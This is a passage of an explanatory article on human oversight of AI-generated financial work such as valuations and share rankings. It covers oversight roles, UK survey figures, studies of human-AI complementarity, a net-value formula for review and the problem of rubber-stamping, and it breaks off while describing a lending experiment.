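# Human oversight of generative AI in financial decisions: error-catching, moral responsibility and accountability

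## What it means to keep a human in charge of AI-generated financial decisions

Human oversight of generative AI in finance means that a person reviews, monitors or sets limits on financial work that an AI system produces. Generative AI is software, mostly built on large language models, that produces text, figures or code in response to an instruction (the prompt). Banks, asset managers and company boards use it to value companies, rank shares and draft plans, but they usually leave the final decision to a person. They do so because a reviewer may catch mistakes, and because others then have someone to hold accountable if a decision goes badly. A given arrangement may serve only one of these purposes, or neither.

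### From prompt to sign-off

A company valuation is usually a spreadsheet with a few pages of text, ending in a figure for what the business is worth to a buyer. To rank shares, the model scores each company on measures such as profitability or earnings growth and combines the scores, so that a portfolio manager can buy from the top of the list. A strategic plan for a board is mostly prose about markets to enter or businesses to sell, with forecasts attached.

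The route to a decision is much the same for each. An analyst writes a prompt that names the company, the purpose and the method, and attaches the annual reports or gives the system access to a database. The system extracts figures, fills gaps with assumptions, calculates, and writes up the result. The analyst reads the draft and accepts it, changes it or sends it back. A portfolio manager or investment committee then decides, often from the first page and the final number, and a trader or another program places the order. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In a share purchase, the estimated value is a prediction, "buy" is a recommendation, the committee's vote is the decision and the order is its execution. A firm can put a person between any two consecutive steps.

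In April, *FrontierFinance* (2026) reported a test in which AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools) produced complete drafts of financial models about twenty times faster than human analysts. But the agents occasionally mixed invented values with valid ones, and they often typed in fixed numbers where a formula belonged, so that a model looked finished but nobody could update it.

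Construction faults of that kind are rarer in the strongest systems. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), an October test of agents building financial spreadsheets, errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet accounted for only 13% of the failed attempts by the twelve Claude and GPT agents. Misreading the task or poor professional judgement accounted for 85%. For instance, some agents produced spreadsheets with correct arithmetic that repaid a company's debt only out of cash, leaving a committed credit line unused.

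Small error rates also add up over a long document. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos on 30 companies over 12 quarters, and checked 77,272 claims against official filings. The filings contradicted between 1.17% and 1.77% of the claims, depending on the agent. But the average memo contained about 54 claims, and 37% to 41% of the memos had at least one that the filings contradicted. A reviewer of such a memo has to find the few errors among dozens of sound claims.

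Sending a draft back to the model does not guarantee that it will fix the error. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), a study of models that score shares, describes a model that corrected a company's return on equity in its text but kept calculating with the old figure. Professionals do not set a high standard for assumptions either, and much of the judgement in a valuation goes into choosing them. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) graded investment reports by AI agents and by professional analysts from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). The highest average mark for assumptions was 2.00, which went to Google's Gemini agent.

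### A valuation that is 17% too high

Suppose an AI drafts a valuation of a company with a standard formula:

value = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the yearly return investors demand for the risk they take. The growth rate is how fast the cash flow is assumed to rise each year, forever. The formula gives the sum of all future cash flows, each discounted to its present value. Next year's cash flow is divided by (1 + discount rate), the following year's is larger by the growth rate but is divided by (1 + discount rate) twice, and so on. As long as the growth rate stays below the discount rate, the terms shrink and the sum equals the fraction above.

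The draft uses a cash flow of 100 million, a discount rate of 9% and growth of 3%, which gives a value of 100 / 0.06, or 1,667 million. The company's filings and the market studies in the file support growth of only 2%. That gives 100 / 0.07, or 1,429 million, so the draft is about 17% too high. The extra percentage point of growth adds 238 million because the formula divides by the small gap between the discount rate and the growth rate.

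An analyst approves the draft, and a fund buys the company at the drafted value. Recalculating the formula would not have exposed the error, because the arithmetic was correct. She could have found it only by asking where the 3% came from and checking the source documents.

### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

The analyst is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve each AI output before it takes effect. The fund does not buy without her signature. A different fund might let an AI revalue several hundred holdings every night and trade on the results within fixed limits, while a manager watches the positions and can stop the system. That manager is a human on the loop, because trades go through unless he intervenes.

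Somebody also decided what the AI should aim for and what it may do. An investment committee might choose the valuation method, cap the size of any position, and forbid growth assumptions above 2% without written evidence. Some writers call this role "human over the loop". The people in it may never see a draft, but in the example their limit on growth would have stopped the 3% assumption before it reached the analyst.

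The first two arrangements differ in more than strictness. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses Baum and Laux's distinction between a person in the loop, who is "constitutive" (the process yields no output without her), and a person on the loop, who is "corrective" (the process runs without him, but he can prevent or change what it produces). On their account, only the corrective position is oversight in the full sense, because a good assessment needs judgement at least partly independent of the system under scrutiny. This definition is demanding, and financial firms commonly count approval as oversight. But it identifies a real weakness in the analyst's position, because if she wrote the prompt, chose the documents and spent the morning working on the draft, she helped produce the number she is supposed to check.

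*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, have called human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, which would make the people who chose the method and the limits responsible too.

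### The five roles of the Mills Review

Real arrangements fall between these positions. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) offers a finer scale, with five roles for the human as AI takes on more of the work. The study was published in July for the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. Each role's name describes the human, so a "consultant" is a person whom the AI consults.

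The Review concerns retail finance, and Kirk, Toms and colleagues, in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, warn firms with mainly wholesale business against reading its findings straight across. The roles themselves carry over to an investment firm without much strain:

| Human role | Division of work | Retail example from Mills | Comparable task in an investment firm |
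|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI helps on request | Summarising product terms | AI extracts five years of cash flows from filings; the analyst builds the valuation |
| Collaborator | Human and AI plan and act together | Comparing savings products with the user's input | Analyst and AI build the valuation together, trying out growth rates |
| Consultant | AI leads, human gives guidance | Building a switching plan and asking for preferences | AI ranks 200 shares and asks the portfolio manager how much risk to allow |
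| Approver | AI prepares or acts, human signs off key steps | Preparing a transfer for approval | AI drafts the valuation and the buy order; the analyst signs |
| Observer | AI acts within limits, human monitors | Executing approved actions and logging them | AI rebalances a portfolio every day; the manager watches the results |

Mills is a little unclear about the middle of the scale. In one passage, the AI at the consultant stage recommends "while the human decides"; in another, the AI leads and the human only gives guidance. The difference is large when the AI produces a ranked list of shares. A manager who picks from the list has made an investment decision, whereas one who has only stated a risk preference has left most of that decision to the AI's ranking.

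The analyst in the valuation example is an approver. Kirk and colleagues read the Review as finding that the UK's rules on managers' accountability work well for the first three roles and come under pressure at the last two. Mills does not expect every use of AI to reach the end of the scale. He expects firms to automate routine, reversible tasks and keep stronger controls on high-value actions. Buying a company for 1,667 million is a high-value action that is neither routine nor easy to reverse. He also cautions that review weakens when reviewers have too much to read, lack the right information or trust the output too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

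### Whether the review helped, and who answers for it

Whether the analyst's review improved the decision depends on what the fund would have done without it. The fund would have bought at 1,667 million either way, so the review did not improve the decision. If she had changed the growth rate to 2%, the review would have been worth up to 238 million to the fund. A review can also do harm. If she had distrusted the draft and cut growth to 1%, the valuation would have fallen to 1,250 million, well below what the evidence supports, and the fund might have passed up a fair purchase.

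Accountability for the purchase is a separate matter. The analyst's signature did not change the number, but it gave the fund's managers a named person to question. She would still be answerable for approving a growth rate that the file did not support, even if the company's value doubled for an unrelated reason.

"Answering for" a decision covers three notions that people conflate in ordinary speech. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise for an action or outcome. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for a loss or bear a penalty. All three often fall on the same person or firm, but the details of the purchase can be changed so that any one of them applies without the other two.

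A person can be morally responsible without being accountable or legally liable. For example, a retired colleague, whom the analyst has shown the draft as a courtesy, notices the unsupported 3% and keeps quiet because he would enjoy seeing her fail. He deserves blame, but he has no job in which anyone could call him to account for the valuation. He also usually has no legal duty to speak up, so he owes the fund nothing.

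The fund's chief investment officer may be in the reverse position. She hired competent analysts, gave them time and access to the documents, and required that every growth rate be checked. She is still accountable, because the board can call on her to explain the purchase and cut her bonus if the explanation is poor. This is true even if she did nothing blameworthy and no law obliges her to cover the loss.

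An insurer that covers the fund against valuation mistakes has only the liability. It must pay under the policy, although it had no part in the purchase and nobody expects it to defend the growth rate.

Whether the analyst is to blame for missing the error depends on how much time she had and whether she could check the sources, which no one can tell from her signature. It is fair to blame her if she had a free afternoon and the filings on her desk. If her employer gave her four minutes and no access to the sources, she may still have to explain herself to her manager, but much of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job that way.

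### How far financial firms rely on human review

The latest official figures for the UK come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that it ran with the FCA and published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The questions about agents went to the 105 firms that completed the full survey, and 80% of those had deployed them. The firms described several kinds of use:

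| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

People therefore still make most of the decisions. No more than 9% of firms had agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, or planned to within the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times story that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). But where agents do act, more firms reported relying on preset rules than on a person's approval.

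The sample is small and the firms reported on themselves. They said where a person stands in the process, but not what that person checks. Some of the other answers are less reassuring. DIGIT reports that only around half of the firms monitor their AI systems on an ongoing basis, and 凤凰网 reports that 24% have an in-depth understanding of the AI systems they buy from outside suppliers. An analyst can compare a growth rate with a filing without knowing how the model works, but a manager on the loop needs to know much more to judge when the system is likely to go wrong.

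The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) drew on 628 firms, AI suppliers and regulators across 151 jurisdictions. In it, 55% of financial firms named the loss of human oversight among the main risks of AI. They were much less settled on who should be responsible when AI causes harm. Only 18% placed primary responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with 38% of regulators, and 35% preferred to decide case by case.

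## When human review improves a valuation or a portfolio

Firms that have a person review AI-drafted valuations or portfolios usually expect better decisions as a result. The expectation rests on four premises:

1. The AI makes errors that matter.
2. The reviewer knows something the AI does not, or can check something it got wrong.
3. The reviewer does not tend to make the same errors as the AI.
4. The reviewer acts on the difference, changing wrong outputs and leaving right ones alone.

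If all four hold, the person and the AI can together decide better than either does alone. Researchers call this complementarity, or sometimes synergy, and it is a strict standard. A mediocre analyst who gets help from an excellent model will usually do better than she did before, but the pair may still do worse than the model alone. A firm deciding whether to add a reviewer to a working AI needs to compare the pair with the AI alone.

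The review of the 1,667 million valuation failed on the fourth premise, because the analyst never checked the growth rate.

### Errors that a reviewer can find

In *FrontierFinance*, finance professionals graded the financial models that human experts and two AI agents built for ten tasks. The humans averaged 77.2%, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 61.8%. The humans' lead over GPT-5.4 was larger on the two valuations that discounted future cash flows, as the 1,667 million valuation did. They scored 88.6% and 85.0% on these, while GPT-5.4 scored 78.7% and 70.5%. But GPT-5.4 beat the human expert on three of the ten tasks. In JPMorgan's *Deep FinResearch Bench*, professionals also did better than the best AI agents at share research. Both tests date from April, and stronger AI models have appeared since, so the gap today is probably smaller.

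The graders also judged whether each model would be more efficient to revise or rebuild. They would have rebuilt one of the human models, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's. Careful checking is slow too, as grading took more than two and a half hours per task, longer than the agents took to produce the draft.

A reviewer who has the client's file can easily correct some errors. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked four GPT models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients, then worked out which facts about a client best predicted the recommendation. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly counted. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, drew on more of the facts. A human adviser who knows that an "aggressive" client needs the money in two years can see that a portfolio full of shares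 does not suit him, but only if she checks it against his circumstances. Ross and Lo warn that this fault is hard to find by spot-checking, because each recommendation reads well by itself.

Some knowledge that matters to a valuation is not recorded in any file. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared stock analysts with an "AI analyst", a machine-learning system that predates the spread of generative AI. Trained on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators, the system predicted returns better than most of the analysts. The analysts did better where institutional knowledge was crucial, such as when a company had many intangible assets or was in financial distress, while the system did better when information was transparent but plentiful.

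Cao and colleagues then added the analysts' forecasts to the machine's inputs. According to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), an early version of this combined model beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts and beat the machine alone in most years. The business school Maryland Smith (2024) reports that the combined model avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the machine's.

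The combined model in this study took a human forecast as one input among many and determined how much weight to give it. Nobody reviewed the model's output, although writers on AI oversight often cite the result in favour of human review. The study is good evidence that analysts have knowledge a machine lacks, but it did not test whether they would use that knowledge well when reviewing a finished AI draft. In a working-paper version, Cao and colleagues also found that the machine's lead shrank over time as analysts gained access to new kinds of data and to AI resources within their own firms.

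### When the reviewer shares the AI's errors

A second opinion is of little use if it is wrong in the same places as the first. This is a particular concern in finance because the models draw on what analysts write.

Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 analyst reports on individual companies, each of which opened with a bullish, neutral or bearish rating. They gave 19 language models three versions of the reports (with the rating, without it, and with a false rating in its place) and asked each model for its own rating. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time when the report omitted the rating and 94.6% of the time when the report included it.

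High agreement alone does not prove copying, since the model and the analyst may have drawn the same conclusion from the same facts. The false ratings are a better test because they always differed from the analyst's real rating. GPT-5 followed them 33.5% of the time, and the other models ranged from 11% to 60%. When GPT-5 saw no rating, it disagreed with the analyst in only 12.6% of cases, so it could have matched the false rating by coincidence in at most 12.6%. One false sentence at the top of the report therefore seems to have changed GPT-5's answer in at least a fifth of cases.

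The analyst opinions it absorbed were mostly wrong. Analysts rated 72% of the companies bullish and 0.3% bearish. Hu and Zhao sorted the same shares by their later returns and classed 30% as bullish, 40% as neutral and 30% as bearish. By that standard, the analysts were right 33% of the time, compared with 40% for someone who wrote "neutral" on every report.

Suppose a fund's AI reads such reports and rates a share bullish, and the reviewer is an analyst with the same habitual optimism. She will find the rating sensible and may even count it as independent support for her own view, although it partly reflects the opinions of analysts like her. Removing the opening sentence, which gives the rating, does not solve the problem, because the opinion runs through the rest of the report. Doing so changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for GPT-5, GPT-4 and the two Claude models in the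 test. Removing every sentence with strongly opinionated wording helped a little more, by about two points for GPT-4 and half a point for GPT-5.

*Fin-Bias* measured agreement with the writers of reports, not with reviewers. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured shared error directly. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the errors of human forecasters and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.963, where 1 is a perfect correlation. On predictions of the results of social-science experiments, the correlation was only 0.216. Part of the ForecastBench correlation probably comes from events that nobody could foresee, which make everyone wrong in the same direction and produce errors that no reviewer could correct. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that told the model to be contrarian or to look for what people miss. These often lowered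 the correlation but made it negative in only one case.

They also worked out how much shared error a person can tolerate. Take someone who has an estimate of her own and sees the AI's, but does not know how accurate the AI is. She can be certain of improving on her own estimate only if

shared error < (the least signal the AI is sure to carry) × (the share of noise in her own estimate)

Shared error here is the covariance between the expert's error and the AI's, and the AI's signal is the covariance of its estimate with the truth. If half of the variation in the expert's estimates is noise, the shared error has to be less than half of the signal she can count on. If her estimates contain little noise, the shared error has to be a very small fraction of that signal. If she knew the AI's track record, the condition would be far looser, and any information in its estimate that was not already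 in hers would help. A fund can therefore help its reviewers by keeping a record of its AI's past valuations and how they turned out, even when the reviewers' errors overlap with the AI's.

Averaging a person's judgement with a model's may add nothing. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in forecasting how new ventures would perform, in which the best human forecaster combined with the best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) did no better than the model alone. The paper reports the same for every other human-model pairing. However, the forecasters made their judgements separately and could not challenge the AI's reasoning as a reviewer can.

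### More material to check, and the same hours to check it

A reviewer with the right knowledge and independent judgement still needs time to apply them. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compares analyst reports that cited the data supplier FactSet with reports that did not, before and after FactSet added a generative AI tool to its platform in December 2023. The sample contains 46,853 report-company pairs. After the change, the FactSet reports used 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and applied 21% more methods of analysis, and they came out sooner after earnings announcements.

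The earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts, by 0.157 standard deviations. Accuracy fell mainly among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. The decline was mostly too small to detect among analysts with lighter workloads. Xue and colleagues also trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same signals, and its accuracy did not fall. They conclude that the information was sound but busy analysts could not process all of it.

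Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet but not who had used the AI tool, and their sample ends in October 2024. The analysts were writing reports with AI help rather than reviewing finished drafts, but both tasks require people to verify and reconcile what the AI finds. The study is the closest thing to a generative AI follow-up to Cao and colleagues' work, and its findings about what people do with the extra material are much less encouraging.

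### The net value of a review

The four premises are matters of degree, and a simple formula puts them together. The net value of reviewing one AI output is

V = p·d·L − (1 − p)·w·M − K

Here p is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and L is the average loss that a correction avoids. The second term is the harm from review, where w is the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes and M is the average loss from doing so. K is the cost of the review, mostly the reviewer's time. V is measured relative to using the AI's output without review.

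Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong outputs (d = 0.5) and spoils one right output in twenty (w = 0.05). Let L be 100, M be 60 and K be 1, in thousands of pounds. The result depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong:

| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from corrected errors | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Loss from right outputs changed | 2.70 | 2.94 |
| Cost of the review | 1.00 | 1.00 |
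| Net value per decision | +1.30 | −2.94 |

The reviewer is exactly as good in the second column as in the first. She has become a net cost because the model improved: there are fewer errors for her to catch and more sound work for her to damage. Setting V to zero gives the error rate at which she breaks even:

p = (w·M + K) / (d·L + w·M) = 4 / 53, or about 7.5%

At an error rate of 2%, the gain from her corrections barely covers the cost of her time, so she would break even only if she left every correct output unchanged. If she caught every error (d = 1) but still spoiled 5% of correct outputs (w = 0.05), the net value would be −1.94. She needs to improve on both counts. If she caught every error and spoiled only 1% of correct outputs, the review would be worth about 0.4 per decision.

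Reserving human review for the largest decisions helps only if L grows more than M. If both are ten times larger, review at a 2% error rate loses 20.4 per decision. If L is 1,000 and M stays at 60, the same review is worth about +6. L can exceed M by this much when a firm buys an overvalued company, because the buyer cannot easily undo the purchase, while a fund that wrongly turns down a fair price can often find another investment. A firm can also lower M by limiting what the reviewer is allowed to do. If she can send a valuation back with a question but cannot overwrite it, a mistaken objection causes a delay and perhaps no other harm.

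The formula simplifies in several ways. It treats each output as right or wrong, but a growth rate can be slightly too high, and a reviewer can replace one bad number with another. It holds d constant as p falls, although the errors a better model still makes may be harder to spot. Those errors could also be larger, which would raise L. The formula also measures only the quality of the decision, so a firm might accept a negative V to have someone who can answer for the result.

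Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a related result for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final decision follows both of them whenever they agree. Then the pair is more accurate than the AI alone if and only if the person is right more often than wrong in the cases where her view prevails over the AI's. When both kinds of mistake cost the same and the review is free, this is the same as V being positive, which means p·d is greater than (1 − p)·w.

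They checked the theory on seven sets of medical data. In one, radiologists first read knee scans alone, then saw a simulated AI's reading, and then decided. The AI alone was right 80% of the time, the radiologists alone 76%, and the final decisions 77%. According to the published counts, the radiologists reached the right answer in 203 of the 306 cases that the AI got wrong (d = 66%), but ended up wrong in 249 of the 1,242 cases that it got right (w = 20%). They fixed two thirds of the AI's errors but still made the overall result worse, because the AI had given four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

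The pairs failed to beat the AI in four of the seven datasets, and in all four the AI was the stronger party. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. Overconfidence among the radiologists explains the counts from the knee study at least as well. The radiologists kept a wrong answer 238 times when the AI was right, and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. Analysts may behave differently from radiologists, but a firm that wants to estimate d and w could collect the same counts by having analysts record their own view before they see the AI's.

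### Ten months of Spanish shares

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a March working paper by Ricardo Crisóstomo and Diana Mykhalyuk of the CNMV, Spain's securities regulator, reports the most direct test of human correction in a portfolio. Every month from April 2025 to January 2026, they had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index, the IBEX 35, from 0 to 1 on how likely each share was to beat the market. For each model, they then formed a hypothetical portfolio that bought the five shares with the highest scores and sold short the five with the lowest, meaning it sold borrowed shares to profit if their prices fell. Because the models made their predictions before the returns existed, the study avoids a common flaw of tests on past data, in which models may have learned the answers in training.

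The experiment compared three ways of using the models. The first was a simple question of the kind a casual investor might type. The second was a structured prompt that named six categories, such as valuation and growth, with two measures in each and fixed weights for all of them. (It also promised the model a $1,000 tip.) In the third, a person went through the scores from the structured prompt one by one and had the model correct its mistakes over several rounds. These are the averages across the four models:

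| | Simple question | Structured prompt | With human correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly return above the index | 0.35% | 2.24% | 3.04% |
| Information ratio | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Directional accuracy | 0.554 | 0.579 | 0.571 |

The information ratio is the average monthly excess return divided by its standard deviation, so for the same average it is higher when gains are steady than when they are erratic. Directional accuracy is the share of all 35 companies for which the model correctly predicted whether they would beat the index.

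The people correcting the scores had plenty to do. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk sort the models' errors into four classes:

| Class of error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding data | A model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG for Amadeus IT Group, a different company | Looking at the source document |
| Interpreting financial measures | A model marked a share down for a low price relative to earnings, which can mean that it is cheap | Knowing what the measure means |
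| Calculating | A model gave a weighted score of 0.71 where its own inputs produced 0.56 | Redoing the sum |
| Monitoring and explaining its own work | A model gave every bank the same default score of 0.85 | Comparing the banks' scores |

Software could find some of these errors more cheaply than a person. A program that recalculates every weighted score has a very low K and almost never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk recommend automatic checks like this, and keep expert review for matters such as conflicting sources and one-off events that distort a company's figures.

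Their conclusion that these models need substantial human oversight is broader than the figures support. Of the improvement of 2.69 percentage points a month, 1.89 came from the structured prompt and 0.80 from the correction, so about 70% of the gain came before anyone reviewed a score. People also did the work behind that 70%, but as humans over the loop, by choosing the measures and the weights.

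Correction also helped some models more than others. ChatGPT's monthly excess return doubled from 1.5% to 3.0%, and Perplexity's rose from 2.3% to 3.5%. Gemini, which had made fewer errors, went only from 2.8% to 3.0%. DeepSeek went from 2.4% to 2.7%, and its corrected result was significant only at the weak 10% level. This pattern roughly matches the net-value formula, which predicts the smallest gains where the model already does well.

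Directional accuracy fell from 0.579 to 0.571 with human correction. That is about 0.3 fewer correct predictions a month across 35 shares, which is evidence of neither harm nor better judgement. Returns could still rise because the portfolio used only the ten most extreme scores.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk tested whether each portfolio beat the index, but not whether the corrected portfolios beat the structured ones, which is the comparison needed to judge the value of review. The published ratios imply that the corrected portfolios' excess returns varied by 3.4 to 5.4 percentage points from month to month. Over ten months, that makes each model's average uncertain by 1.1 to 1.7 points, more than the 0.80-point difference between the two methods. A test on the monthly differences might be more precise, since the portfolios probably held many of the same shares, but the paper does not include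 one.

This ranking looks fragile, because it reversed on information ratio when Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, in the same paper, blended in scores based on companies' regulatory filings. The corrected portfolios' excess return fell to 2.0% a month and their information ratio to 0.37, below the structured portfolios' 0.44. DeepSeek had trouble reading long attachments, but the structured portfolios still had the higher ratio without it, at 0.69 against 0.50 for the corrected ones.

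The paper also does not deduct trading costs, although the portfolios changed every month. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists this omission among five common faults in research on language models in finance. Of the 164 papers it reviewed, at most 28% discussed any given fault. Trading costs would have lowered returns for the structured and corrected portfolios alike, so they matter more for whether the strategy makes money than for whether review helps. The reviewer's time matters for both questions. Reviewing 35 scores from each of four models takes 140 checks a month, and the returns do not reflect that cost. Corrections could also continue past the first trading day, although returns were counted from that day. The reviewers used only earlier information, but a real fund that finished its corrections late could not have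 bought at the first day's prices.

The study also doesn't report how often the models erred, how many scores the reviewers changed or how many of those changes were mistaken, so nobody can work out p, d or w from it. The models are now out of date, and they were improving even during the test. DeepSeek's excess return without filings rose from 0.64% a month in the first part of the period to 3.2% in the second. Human correction probably helped the weaker models of 2025, but this evidence is not a reliable guide to how much it would add to the models that firms use now.

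### Complementarity across hundreds of experiments

Researchers have studied this question much more often outside finance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, which makes experiments with different scales comparable. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

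The average combines two opposite results. The person and the AI together beat either one alone when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers add the most where they would do better than the AI on their own, as with the distressed companies in Cao and colleagues' study.

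Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published a successor to their earlier analysis, in *AutoAnalysis*. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI alone, and AI agents keep it up to date. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments measured the AI by itself. The results also vary a great deal between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Still, the two analyses have almost no studies in common, and their results are close.

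A person and a language model can make better decisions together than either makes separately. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who ordered stock with a language model's help scored about 10% higher than the person or the model working separately, whichever did better. In all three cases, the output of a conventional planning algorithm was available.

How people and AI divide the work may matter as much as which of them is better at it. In most of the earlier experiments, both made the whole decision and the person had the last word, which is also how a firm reviews a finished valuation. In the newer analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. They call this finding exploratory because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. In a valuation, the AI would extract the cash flows and do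 the arithmetic, while the analyst would set the growth rate from the filings before seeing any draft. She would then have had to look for evidence on growth, because there would have been no draft with a 3% rate for her to approve.

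## Whether reviewers catch errors or simply approve

The analyst's signature approving the 1,667 million valuation would look the same whether she had read it closely and found it convincing or signed it unread. Rubber-stamping is approval without a check that could have led to a different result. The test is whether the reviewer would have decided differently if the output had been wrong.

The same reviewer can catch one error and simply approve another. The analyst checked the draft for absurd results but approved its 3% growth rate without checking it. If the draft had assumed growth of 8%, the formula would have valued the company at 10,000 million, and she would surely have sent it back. But she would have signed a draft with growth of 2%, the rate the filings support, just as readily as the one she signed.

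### Why approval rates prove little

A firm that suspects rubber-stamping will probably look first at how often its reviewers approve. In its draft guidance on AI, the Financial Stability Board asks firms to analyse patterns of overrides for signs of rubber-stamping, according to *Response to Consultation*, a submission from EthicAI, a company that assesses AI systems. An override is a reviewer's decision, right or wrong, to change or reject what the AI proposed.

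Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 valuations, 20 of which are wrong, and compare four reviewers:

| Reviewer | Drafts approved | Wrong drafts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 100% | 0 of 20 |
| Rejects one draft in fifty at random | 98% | 0.4 of 20, on average |
| Finds every error and changes nothing else | 98% | 20 of 20 |
| Finds half the errors and changes 5% of the right drafts | 94% | 10 of 20 |

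The random reviewer and the perfect one have the same approval rate. Even the reviewer who approves everything has a rate only two percentage points higher, and that gap narrows as the AI improves.

The firm needs to know how often a reviewer corrects outputs that are known to be wrong. *From Text to Trust* (2025), a study of how people use AI advice, measures over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong decisions that a person followed, and under-reliance, the share of its right decisions that the person did not follow. For yes-or-no decisions, over-reliance is 1 − d in the net-value formula and under-reliance is w. The firm needs both measures because a reviewer who changes half of the wrong drafts and half of the right ones corrects many errors, even though her decisions do not depend on whether a draft is wrong.

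A firm can gather these figures only slowly from ordinary work. At an error rate of 2%, it needs 1,000 reviews to accumulate 20 wrong drafts, and it has to identify those drafts without relying on the reviewer. If the reviewer corrected 10 of the 20, her true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Researchers avoid this problem by planting errors, but the experiments closest to finance have mostly measured something else.

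### Executives, bankers and auditors

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 300 managers and executives, which Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. Each participant saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Those who then consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average and became less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20 and became more accurate. The ChatGPT users also showed more overconfidence, which the researchers inferred partly from pinpoint forecasts.

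The optimism may have come from the model. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models extrapolate past returns too far, and that their forecasts are too high and their ranges too narrow. Nvidia's price had risen steeply, so a model with these biases would have predicted further rises, and the executives apparently did not discount its answer enough.

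However, everyone forecast Nvidia's share price, so the accuracy results depend heavily on how that one price then moved. The executives were also asking for advice rather than reviewing a draft, and the experiment contained no planted error. It is evidence that a language model can make experienced people's estimates worse, but it did not measure how often people correct a model's errors.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals who had to accept or override AI advice on hiring and lending (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The "applicants" were 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany. In the lending version, each applicant received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. In the hiring version, applicants added up numbers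 for five minutes. The team then trained a conventional machine-learning model, not a language model, to predict who would perform well.

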